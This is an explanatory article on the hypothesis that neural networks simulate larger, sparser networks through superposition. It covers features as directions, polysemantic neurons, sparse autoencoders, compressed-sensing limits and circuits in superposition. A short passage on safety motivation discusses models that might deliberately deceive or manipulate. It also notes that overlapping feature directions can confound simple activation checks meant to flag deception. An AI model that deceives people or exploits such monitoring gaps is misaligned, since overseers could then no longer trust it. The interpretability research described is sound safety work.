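# The Hypothesis That a Neural Network Is a Compressed Version of a Larger, Sparser Network

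## Neurons, features and the problem of mixed meanings

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training on examples sets the weights, so no programmer chooses them or writes down what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards how a trained network recognises a cat or completes a sentence. One of its most influential ideas is that the observed model, meaning the trained network under study, is a compressed version of a larger one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its present form when it suggested that trained networks noisily simulate much bigger, sparser ones. The suggestion addressed a practical difficulty in interpreting networks, whose parts often seem to mean several things at once.

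### What happens inside a layer

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called its activation vector. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activation vector changes with every input. An activation vector can be treated as a point in space. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 512 numbers marks a point in a 512-dimensional space, where "length", "angle" and "direction" keep their meaning.

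Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on each token separately.

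An MLP layer first multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of weights, which gives one weighted sum per neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function to each sum separately to get that neuron's activation. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Finally, a second matrix maps the activations back to the size of the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron's part in this last step as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

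Many newer models have a slightly more complex nonlinear step, in which a "gate" value multiplies a second weighted sum, but "neuron" still means the same thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for one unit in the middle of the MLP whose output is a single number, taken after the nonlinearity.

### Which axes matter

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation vector to mean something by itself. Suppose we rotate every stream vector by the same fixed rotation and adjust all the matrices that write to the stream or take input from it to compensate. Every coordinate changes, but the model still gives the same output for every input, so the choice of axes is arbitrary.

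The same trick fails for neurons, because the ReLU acts on one coordinate at a time. Take two neurons whose weighted sums are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neurons' axes are therefore built into the computation in a way that the stream's axes are not. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis encourages meanings to line up with single neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will.

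Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times bigger than any other, which should not happen if the stream's axes are arbitrary, as the theory holds. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. They then trained models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. The outliers disappeared from the stream and the models performed essentially as well as before, so the outliers were not necessary for performance. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Later findings collected in *S2D* (2026), a paper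 about making activations easier to compress, are consistent with this, since networks trained by plain gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling, show much milder extremes. Training can therefore make some of the stream's axes distinctive, but that is no reason to look for a meaning in each of them.

### Features as directions

If single coordinates of the stream carry no particular meaning, the meanings must be somewhere else. A property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curved edge here", is usually called a feature.

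The term "feature" is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They had considered counting any function of the input, but that would make a mixture like "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They had also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but that could exclude a chemical regularity that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might have learned before any chemist noticed it. They admit that their definition is slightly circular, and it already depends on the idea of a larger network.

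The standard assumption is that a network stores each feature as its own direction in activation space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add up.

A stream with only two dimensions is enough to show this. Let "French" have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "legal language" the direction (−0.6, 0.8); both arrows have length 1 and they meet at a right angle. A French contract comes along, with "French" at strength 2 and "legal language" at strength 1. The activation vector is

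2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.0, 2.0).

Neither coordinate is designed to equal the strength of either feature. To recover the strength of "French", one multiplies each coordinate of the vector by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the products: 1.0 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 2.0. The same operation with the other feature's direction gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, so both strengths are recovered exactly.

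This operation is a weighted sum, which is the first thing a neuron in the next layer computes, so a neuron can pick out a feature stored this way in one step. That is a large part of why researchers find the assumption plausible. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. The assumption covers only the last step, from features to vector. Computing the features themselves, such as whether a text is French, may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

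### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron's axis is also a direction, and the ReLU encourages features to align with it. Researchers therefore hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, and sometimes they found this. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and described neurons that respond to curved edges at one particular angle. The researchers could trace how the weights build each of these neurons from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. They could even set the weights by hand and get something that behaved much like the original. The field wanted to understand whole networks this way, by learning what the neurons mean and then reading the weights between them as an algorithm.

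Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, in the same network, is the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. It appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which describes how to find out what a neuron responds to by starting with an image of random noise and adjusting it step by step until the neuron fires strongly. A single image made this way can mislead, since it shows only one of the things that might activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* therefore also describes generating several images at once and rewarding them for being different from one another. For unit 55, the resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars.

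The article concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. It also compared neurons with random directions in activation space. The random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than the neurons did. So the neurons' axes have some advantage, as the argument from the ReLU would predict.

Olah and colleagues returned to unit 55 in 2020 and listed its triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The generated images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they rejected the explanation that the neuron detects some subtle visual trait shared by cats and cars. They called neurons that respond to unrelated things in this way polysemantic. Language models seemed to have many of them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small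 transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Listing all of a neuron's meanings doesn't explain what its connections do. A positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron is easy to interpret, but if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links, and its value doesn't show which of the 25 it is there for. Activations are ambiguous as well, since unit 55 firing doesn't by itself show whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

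The problem of mixed meanings slowed research on transformers. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) dealt almost entirely with models without MLP layers, although these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. According to the paper, the clearest way forward required individually interpretable neurons, which the researchers had had little success in finding.

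### More features than dimensions

*Zoom In* offered an explanation for why training produces neurons like this. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such dedicated car neuron. Instead, the car signal is spread over a number of neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a way to save neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them. They named the phenomenon superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata now argues that he and his co-authors misread this evidence.

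The term has since come to mean representing more features than there are dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature can't be added without interfering with at least one of the others. The most even arrangement is three arrows from a common centre, 120 degrees apart.

When the first feature is active at strength 1, measuring the vector along that feature's arrow gives 1, which is correct. Measuring it along either of the other arrows gives −½, although neither of those features is present. This false signal is called interference. Here it is negative, so a ReLU sets it to zero, and the two-dimensional vector gives correct readings for all three features.

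The arrangement fails when more than one feature is on at once. If two are on, the reading for each is 1 − ½ = ½ instead of 1. If all three are on, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when none are on.

How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how few are active at a time. If each of the three features is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, then about 3% of inputs contain exactly one of them and about 0.03% contain two or more. The readings are therefore wrong in roughly one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any of the features. If the features had to be at right angles, the plane could hold only two, and the third would be lost every time it appeared. Fitting all three into the plane is clearly better when features are rare, but it works poorly when they are active half the time.

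There is some reason to expect crowding in real transformers. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain just as many. But nobody knew how many of those neurons passed on distinct information.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. If the French and legal directions above belonged to a pair of neurons, both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be only two features in two dimensions, so no crowding. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four features that never occur together, each equally common and each indicating a different next word. If the neuron fires for just one of the four, the average prediction error (in the usual logarithmic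 measure) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of them, the error drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training to reduce the error therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. When they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, they still got neurons with mixed meanings.

So a mixed neuron is a reason to suspect superposition, but it doesn't prove it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that it might be possible to "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features. If superposition causes the mixing, the features are all present in the network, and one could in principle redraw it with a separate neuron for each. If something else causes the mixing, the redrawn network might be something researchers have made up, perhaps useful but no guide to how the original works. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models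 are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

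## The hypothesis that a network simulates a larger, sparser one

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues developed the idea of unfolding a network into the hypothesis that the networks we observe are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network is imaginary. It represents the same features as the observed model, but each feature has its own neuron, so the features don't interfere with each other.

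### The claim in symbols

Take one layer of the observed model, with m dimensions, and suppose that it represents n features, where n is larger than m. Let x be a list of n numbers, giving the strength of every feature on some input. Most of these numbers are zero. Elhage and colleagues treat x as the activations of the idealized larger network, and the observed layer's activation vector h as a projection of it:

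h = Wx.

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the direction of feature i. The product Wx is a weighted sum of these directions, as in the example of "French" and "legal language".

For the three arrows in a plane, x has three entries and h has two. Measuring h along each arrow means multiplying it by Wᵀ, the transpose of W (its rows and columns swapped), so the three readings together are WᵀWx. The rows of WᵀW are (1, −½, −½), (−½, 1, −½) and (−½, −½, 1). The ones give each feature its correct reading, and the −½ entries are the interference. In the idealized larger network, this matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The 2022 paper's formal test for superposition is that WᵀW has no inverse, which means two different lists x can produce the same h. Here (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both give h = 0.

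The formula h = Wx covers only what a single layer stores, but simulating the larger network also requires reproducing its computation from one layer to the next. Suppose the idealized larger network turns x into a new list x′ at its next layer, where the observed model has the directions W′. To simulate that step, the observed model must turn h into something close to W′x′ without ever writing out x. Elhage and colleagues had trained tiny networks to perform one such step, computing absolute values on overlapping features, and they extrapolated from that result. A model could satisfy h = Wx at every layer and still compute in a way that doesn't correspond to a neat wide network, so evidence about storage isn't necessarily evidence about computation.

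### How large the larger network is

Under the working definition, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote why training a bigger network and looking at its neurons would still not reveal every feature. Any given feature should get its own neuron at some network size, but no single size need be enough for all features at once. Elhage and colleagues expected that even arbitrarily large trained networks could keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. The idealized larger network is therefore not simply a larger trained network.

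The larger network may not have a finite size. A language model would gain a little from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and Elhage and colleagues often imagined an infinite list of features whose importance approaches zero. Their definition of a feature works well for curve detectors, which have their own neurons in many vision models. It helps much less with features that researchers have only hypothesised or only seen in mixtures, which they acknowledge in a footnote are far more common. In practice, researchers have to infer x from the observed model, without a larger one to compare it with.

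### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas behind the hypothesis were older. Neuroscientists had long compared ways a group of neurons could encode things. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from Simon Thorpe, in which the neurons must distinguish sixteen objects that combine four shapes with four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object, such as a red triangle. Eight neurons are enough if four stand for shapes and four for colours. Four are enough if each object has its own pattern of active and inactive neurons, since 2⁴ = 16. People call both smaller codes "distributed", but only the four-neuron code resembles superposition, because it represents more items than it has neurons and fails if two objects appear together.

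Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s. They looked for a set of small patterns that could reconstruct patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns they found resembled the edges that excite cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. In 1997 they extended the method to overcomplete sets, which have more patterns than a patch has dimensions.

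In a 2018 paper, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors. The word "tie" has one vector but several meanings, such as a piece of clothing and a drawn match. They argued that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. Their dictionary had about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space. Each word could use at most five directions, and the directions often matched recognisable senses. This is already close to h = Wx, but it applies to a table of word vectors rather than the layers of a working network.

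Meanwhile, researchers had been finding more evidence of mixed neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay that traces this history, mentions a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The same year, Olah and colleagues introduced the name "superposition" when they found a car feature spread over dog neurons. The 2022 paper combined these lines of work into a claim about whole networks and showed the effect in small trained networks whose features the researchers had chosen.

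### Listing the features is the same as unfolding

Knowing W, the complete list of feature directions, is not enough to recover x from h, because there are more unknowns than equations. If h is the first of the three arrows, x could be (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 1), since equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. If we assume that x is sparse, we can choose (1, 0, 0), which has the fewest nonzero entries of all the lists that produce this h.

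The same search also works with two active features, as long as strengths can't be negative. For x = (1, 1, 0), every other candidate has three nonzero entries, so the search returns the right answer, whereas measuring along the arrows gave ½ for both active features. The search fails when all three features are on. For example, x = (1, 1, 1) gives h = 0, and the sparsest list that gives h = 0 is all zeros.

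Mathematicians call this kind of recovery compressed sensing. Given a list of directions, it can convert the observed model's activations into those of the idealized larger network with high probability. Conversely, anyone who had the unfolded network could list the features by going through its neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the two abilities as equivalent and call any method that provides them a "solution to superposition". A year later, Bricken and colleagues objected that an exact search is computationally very hard and that the network certainly isn't performing one, so a powerful enough search might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

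Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features for safety reasons. They hoped to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and to catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. A partial list can't establish that a model will never do something. The proof they had in mind might show, for instance, that none of the model's deception features take part in certain circuits. They did not expect to show that a model has no such features, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too.

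Superposition also undermines checks that take less work. One could compare a model's activation vector with vectors from known examples of deception and flag the model when they point in similar directions. But when feature directions overlap, an unrelated feature can produce some of that similarity.

### Three routes out of superposition

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get such a list: build models without superposition, find the directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or change the model just enough to make the search easier.

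In "Toy Models of Superposition", a penalty on total activation easily removed superposition from the toy networks, though they then did worse at their task. The paper predicts a large drop in performance for language models, because language seems to contain a great many very rare features. For example, language models presumably know of some of the paper's own authors, who are mentioned in far less than one token in a million. A network without superposition would need several times as many neurons to do as well. Mixture-of-experts models might make this practical, because they divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token. The limit is the amount of arithmetic, not the number of neurons, so if idle neurons require almost no computation, there is less to gain from making one neuron do several jobs.

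Anthropic had already tried changing the architecture by using a nonlinear function called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that it made some features easy to interpret but may have hidden others. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that by April 2024 its researchers had decided SoLU wasn't the right approach to the problem. Bricken and colleagues had by then given up on changing the architecture of language models for this purpose, because removing superposition had not been enough to unmix the neurons. They blamed the standard training objective for favouring mixed neurons. Dictionaries are trained on squared error, which need not have this effect, so they had some hope that the learned dictionary would avoid the problem.

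Searching for the feature directions after training leaves the model and its performance unchanged. One records the activation vectors on many inputs and tries to write them all as sparse combinations of a single overcomplete set of directions. Elhage and colleagues warned that the problem could be very large, with millions of neurons, billions of tokens and possibly a thousand times as many directions as neurons. They also noted that nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and that training has already packed the features as tightly as benefits the model's performance. Searching after training, with sparse autoencoders, nevertheless became the main approach. Bricken and colleagues used them to describe a layer of 512 neurons with up to 131,072 latents. *What are polysemantic neurons* quotes Chris Olah as saying after that work that superposition was now "primarily an engineering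 problem".

The argument for a mixed approach is that a model with slightly less superposition might be noticeably easier to decode. If training has settled on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, then the loss is flat around that point, and a slight reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss.

### Real structure, approximation or heuristic

People mean different things by the hypothesis. On the most literal reading, the idealized larger network is real structure in the observed model, so there is a fact about which features the model has and what W is, even if nobody ever discovers it. Olah and colleagues took this view in 2020 when they called features the fundamental unit of neural networks, though they labelled the claim speculative. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is the "ground truth" for their toy networks, where they had put the features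 in, but that it is very unclear how much generalises to real networks. Later work from the same line of research is less guarded. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the premise that models use superposition to fit in more circuits.

On a more modest reading, the larger network approximates the model with limited accuracy. Sparse directions account for much of what the model does, but part of it works differently, and no dictionary, however large, will capture that part. The words "noisily" and "in some sense" are compatible with this reading. Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) makes the fullest case for it. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks there is good evidence that many properties correspond to directions, but poor evidence that everything a model computes with does.

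He borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might explicitly represent the board, but the process that uses this representation to choose a move can't itself consist entirely of explicit representations. The rule that knights move in an L-shape may exist only as a disposition of many circuits, with no "knight rule" feature. If much of a model's knowledge is like this, checking every feature for danger could miss what matters.

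Smith also points out that a loop counter has a definite role in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input. A network could contain similar features, so the idealized larger network might exist and still be hard for people to interpret. An uninterpretable latent is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the hypothesis.

One can also treat the larger network as only a heuristic that suggests useful methods. Tom Henighan of Anthropic defended a slightly different view in the 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He thought the superposition hypothesis might very well be disproved one day but could still be correct enough to lead to practical gains in safety. He compared it to the theory of caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to reach results about steam engines that still hold.

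Others have declined to choose. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic, but they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features exist in some sense beyond any single model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) called it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. They do think that the strongest version of the assumption about directions, that every concept has one, has turned out to be false for some models. One of the review's 29 authors, Martin Wattenberg, was also a core contributor to the 2022 paper.

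### What the hypothesis predicts

Bricken and colleagues infer that if the model simulates a larger, sparser network, its activations should have a description that is both overcomplete and sparse. Finding one is weak evidence, however, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the training procedure rewards sparsity. Better tests concern properties that the researcher did not build in. Even these tests depend on some method for finding the features, so a failure could mean either that the hypothesis is false or that the method is flawed.

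Learned features should stabilize as dictionaries grow, because the columns of W don't depend on how many latents we train. A small dictionary should find the most important features, and a larger one should find the same ones again and add rarer ones. These additions would eventually stop only if the number of features is finite, so the safer prediction is that larger dictionaries keep the latents found by smaller ones.

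If they don't survive, the method is the first explanation to consider. Smith describes a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with enough room can instead learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. A red square then activates one latent instead of two, so a procedure that rewards sparsity will tend to produce the nine, even though the idealized larger network has only six neurons here. If methods without this incentive also failed to produce a stable list of latents, the continued splitting would count against the hypothesis itself.

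Two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points should also match, except for the order of their latents, because both estimate the same W. A mismatch may only mean that training reached different local optima. It is more serious if both dictionaries are equally sparse and equally accurate, because then sparsity and accuracy don't determine a single set of features. That would count most against the literal reading, since an approximation or a heuristic can have several equally good versions.

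The word "reliably" in the definition of a feature implies that separately trained models will agree on their features, which h = Wx does not imply. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features form across models, but called their own evidence anecdotal. It was mainly curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision networks. They also warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated without being the same feature. If two models turned out to have quite different features, the definition would need replacing, but each model could still be simulating a different larger network.

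The reconstruction error should shrink towards noise. If h = Wx holds exactly, a complete dictionary leaves no error. The error of an incomplete dictionary should consist of features too rare for it to have learned, plus small disturbances from the model's imprecise computation. Growing the dictionary should remove the rare features and leave only unstructured noise. A low error alone is weak evidence because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a dictionary can have one latent for every data point, in which case it explains nothing.

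Even if the error stays large and structured, the method could be the cause. A sparse autoencoder's encoder, which decides which latents are active, is very simple and may miss the right combination even when the dictionary contains the right directions. A more thorough search for the combination, with the directions held fixed, can test this. If the error is still structured after that search, in dictionaries of every practical size and with different training methods, that is evidence against the literal reading and limits how accurate the approximation can be.

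Finally, it should be possible to build a wide network that computes what the observed model computes. This is the only one of these predictions that directly tests whether the model simulates a larger network. Good dictionaries at every layer would not be enough because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, a dictionary describes a layer's activations and not the mechanism that produces them. Testing the prediction requires building the wide network, for example by training sparse replacements for the MLP layers, and comparing it with the observed model.

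An initial failure to build a wide, sparse replacement for the observed model is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since the training may be inadequate or the replacement too small. If larger replacements and better training stopped narrowing the gap between the two, that would be evidence against the claim about computation, though the claim about storage could still be true. Different networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a wide network that matches the observed model's outputs supports the hypothesis only if its intermediate steps match too. If they don't, the model isn't simulating that particular network, though it might be simulating another.

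## How much can be stored and computed in fewer dimensions

A model can simulate a larger network only if the larger network's features and computations fit inside it. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows roughly with the square of its width, as the number of weights does.

### Storing features in almost-orthogonal directions

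A space with m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more if m is large and angles between 85 and 95 degrees are allowed. In 1,000 dimensions, about 99.4% of random pairs of directions fall within that range. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m, or about 0.03 when m is 1,000.

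Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores a million features in random directions, and ten of them are active, each at strength 1. Measuring the activation vector along an inactive feature's direction gives the sum of its ten small overlaps with the active features. Some overlaps are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of √(10/1,000) = 0.1. An active feature gives a reading near 1, so we can count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. An inactive feature's reading has to be five standard deviations above 0 to cross this threshold, and on a bell curve the probability of that is about 2.9 in ten million. With a million features, that makes about 0.3 false positives per input on average. The chance of missing any of the ten active features is below one in a million.

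The number of false readings per input depends heavily on sparsity. It is about 200 with 20 active features and about 6,000 with 40. Adding dimensions helps just as much. With ten features active, 2,000 dimensions could hold a trillion features and still give less than one false reading per input. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, trace this exponential growth in capacity to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well projections into fewer dimensions preserve distances.

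The example assumes that every feature is either off or at strength 1. A feature at strength 0.3 would usually fall below the threshold. The example also assumes that the directions don't depend on which features occur together. If features that often occur together had similar directions, their interference would add up instead of cancelling. Training might also do better than chance, for instance by placing such features at right angles to each other.

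### The compressed-sensing limit

Checking each feature against a threshold is a crude method. Compressed sensing gives a limit that applies to cleverer ones too. To recover every list of n strengths with at most k nonzero entries, and to do so stably, the number of dimensions must satisfy

m = Ω(k log(n/k)),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". For ten active features out of a million, k log(n/k) is 10 × ln(100,000), or about 115. The logarithm comes from the amount of information involved. It takes about 178 bits just to say which ten of a million features are active, and the activation vector has to carry those bits.

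Elhage and colleagues showed that the limit applies to their toy networks. Their theorem assumes that W roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list. If such a network recovers all k-sparse lists with small enough error, one can turn it into a compressed-sensing algorithm by keeping its k largest outputs and adjusting them until they reproduce h exactly. A known lower bound for such algorithms then gives the condition on m.

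They also pointed out that the exponential capacity depends on k, the number of features active at once, staying fixed. Suppose each feature is active on one input in 100,000. Going from a million features to ten million then raises k from ten to a hundred, and k log(n/k) from about 115 to about 1,150. So at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though there can be many features per dimension when features are rare. The number of features can keep growing exponentially with the number of dimensions only if the added features are so rare that k hardly changes.

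### Finding the features again

Bricken and colleagues called an exact search for the sparsest x very hard. B. K. Natarajan proved in 1995 that the general form of this search is NP-hard even when W is known. A fast method that worked in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

The proof translates a known puzzle into a recovery problem. The puzzle is to decide whether 100 groups, chosen from a long list of three-item groups, can together contain each of 300 items exactly once. In the translation, each group becomes a direction with ones at its three items and zeros elsewhere, and h is a list of 300 ones. Each direction has only three nonzero coordinates, so any solution needs at least 100 nonzero entries. A solution with exactly 100 exists only if the puzzle has an answer.

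Such hard cases need specially arranged directions. When the directions overlap little, as random ones do, and x is sparse enough, a fast method recovers x. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that it is enough to find the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that give h.

The sparsest list that gives h also has to be unique. It is unique if x has at most k nonzero entries and every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two different k-sparse lists gave the same h, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would give zero, which linear independence rules out. With three arrows in a plane, any two are independent but all three are not, so this guarantee covers only one active feature at a time.

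In a real model, W is also unknown. Andreas Tillmann proved in 2014 that finding the dictionary that represents a set of examples as sparsely as possible is NP-hard too. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein gave conditions under which W is unique, apart from the order and scale of its columns. Any 2k directions must be independent, every example must combine k features, and the data must include at least k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k features, with no coincidental relations among the features' strengths.

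No dataset could meet the last condition for ten active features out of a million, because there are about 3 × 10⁵³ combinations. But Charles Garfinkle and Christopher Hillar later proved that far fewer combinations can be enough, and that a little noise shifts the directions only slightly. The 2006 theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size, so it doesn't rule out the nine-latent dictionary for three colours and three shapes, which is larger than the true one. Nobody can check whether a language model meets such conditions without already knowing its features.

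### Computing new features from overlapping ones

The usual test case for computation is the logical AND, a new feature that is active only when two other features, such as "French" and "legal language", are both active. If feature strengths are always 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute it, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair soon requires too many neurons.

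Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way for many pairs of features to share neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether a text is both French and legal, they average the neurons connected to both features. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. If only "French" is active, each neuron fires only if its subset contains another active feature. This is rare when few features are active, and averaging makes the remaining error small.

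If at most k features are active at once, and k stays fixed as the number of features n grows, the required number of neurons grows more slowly than any power of n when each input feature has its own coordinate. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors matter at realistic sizes. The proof sketch for the easier case uses about (log n)⁸/ε² neurons, where ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 features, (ln 1,000)⁸ is about 5 million even before dividing by ε², which is ten times the number of neurons that the simple solution needs. The theorem shows that sharing neurons eventually requires fewer of them, but not how many a network of ordinary size would save.

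Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a weighted sum of the neurons can approximate any pairwise AND to within ε. Researchers often train such a weighted sum, called a linear probe, to test whether a model represents a concept. A probe can therefore succeed for a concept that the model never uses. For the same reason, Hänni and colleagues caution that a model may not use all the features that sparse autoencoders find.

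### Counting the weights

A random layer can provide every AND at once because it doesn't have to specify which ones we want. The weights that later read from the layer select them, and the neuron count doesn't include those weights. Adler and Shavit studied a stricter problem, in which the network must produce a particular set of outputs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition.

Their lower limit on network size comes from counting how many different tasks the weights must be able to specify. Suppose a network must rearrange n features into any order we choose. The architecture is the same for every order, so the weights alone must determine which order the network produces. For a million features, specifying an order takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires at least 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide. In general, n outputs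 require on the order of n log n weights and √(n log n) neurons, so a layer of m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. The limit holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, even if the network is allowed to be wrong sometimes.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, computing n chosen ANDs without error using on the order of √n × log n neurons. The construction assumes that the number of active inputs stays constant as the network grows. More generally, k active inputs add a factor of about k × 2ᵏ × log n to the number of neurons. For ten active inputs, k × 2ᵏ is about 10,000, so a construction that is efficient for two active inputs may be of little use for ten.

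The same kind of counting constrains the idealized larger network. Suppose it has a million neurons in each layer. Connecting every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, with freely chosen strengths, would take 10¹² weights. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix in the observed model has only 10⁶. At 16 bits per weight, the matrix holds 16 million bits. Picking out one neuron among a million takes about 20 bits, so the matrix could specify at most 800,000 arbitrary connections, fewer than one per neuron. A full MLP layer with 4,000 neurons has 8 million weights, which raises the limit to about six connections per neuron.

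The larger network can have many more connections than this only if they follow a pattern that takes few bits to describe. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, then at Apollo Research, stated the limit in terms of operations. They argue that a network cannot carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters, however many features it stores. So the observed model might simulate a very wide network, but not one whose neurons are connected arbitrarily.

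### How noise builds up from layer to layer

Bushnaq and Mendel wanted to fit small networks of any kind, not just ANDs, into a larger one. They called the small networks circuits and spread each neuron of a circuit over several neurons of the large network. They calculated that T circuits with p parameters each need a large network with about kTp parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if at most k circuits are active at once. Linda Linsefors found that the multi-layer part of the calculation was wrong, because with this arrangement the noise would grow too much from one layer to the next.

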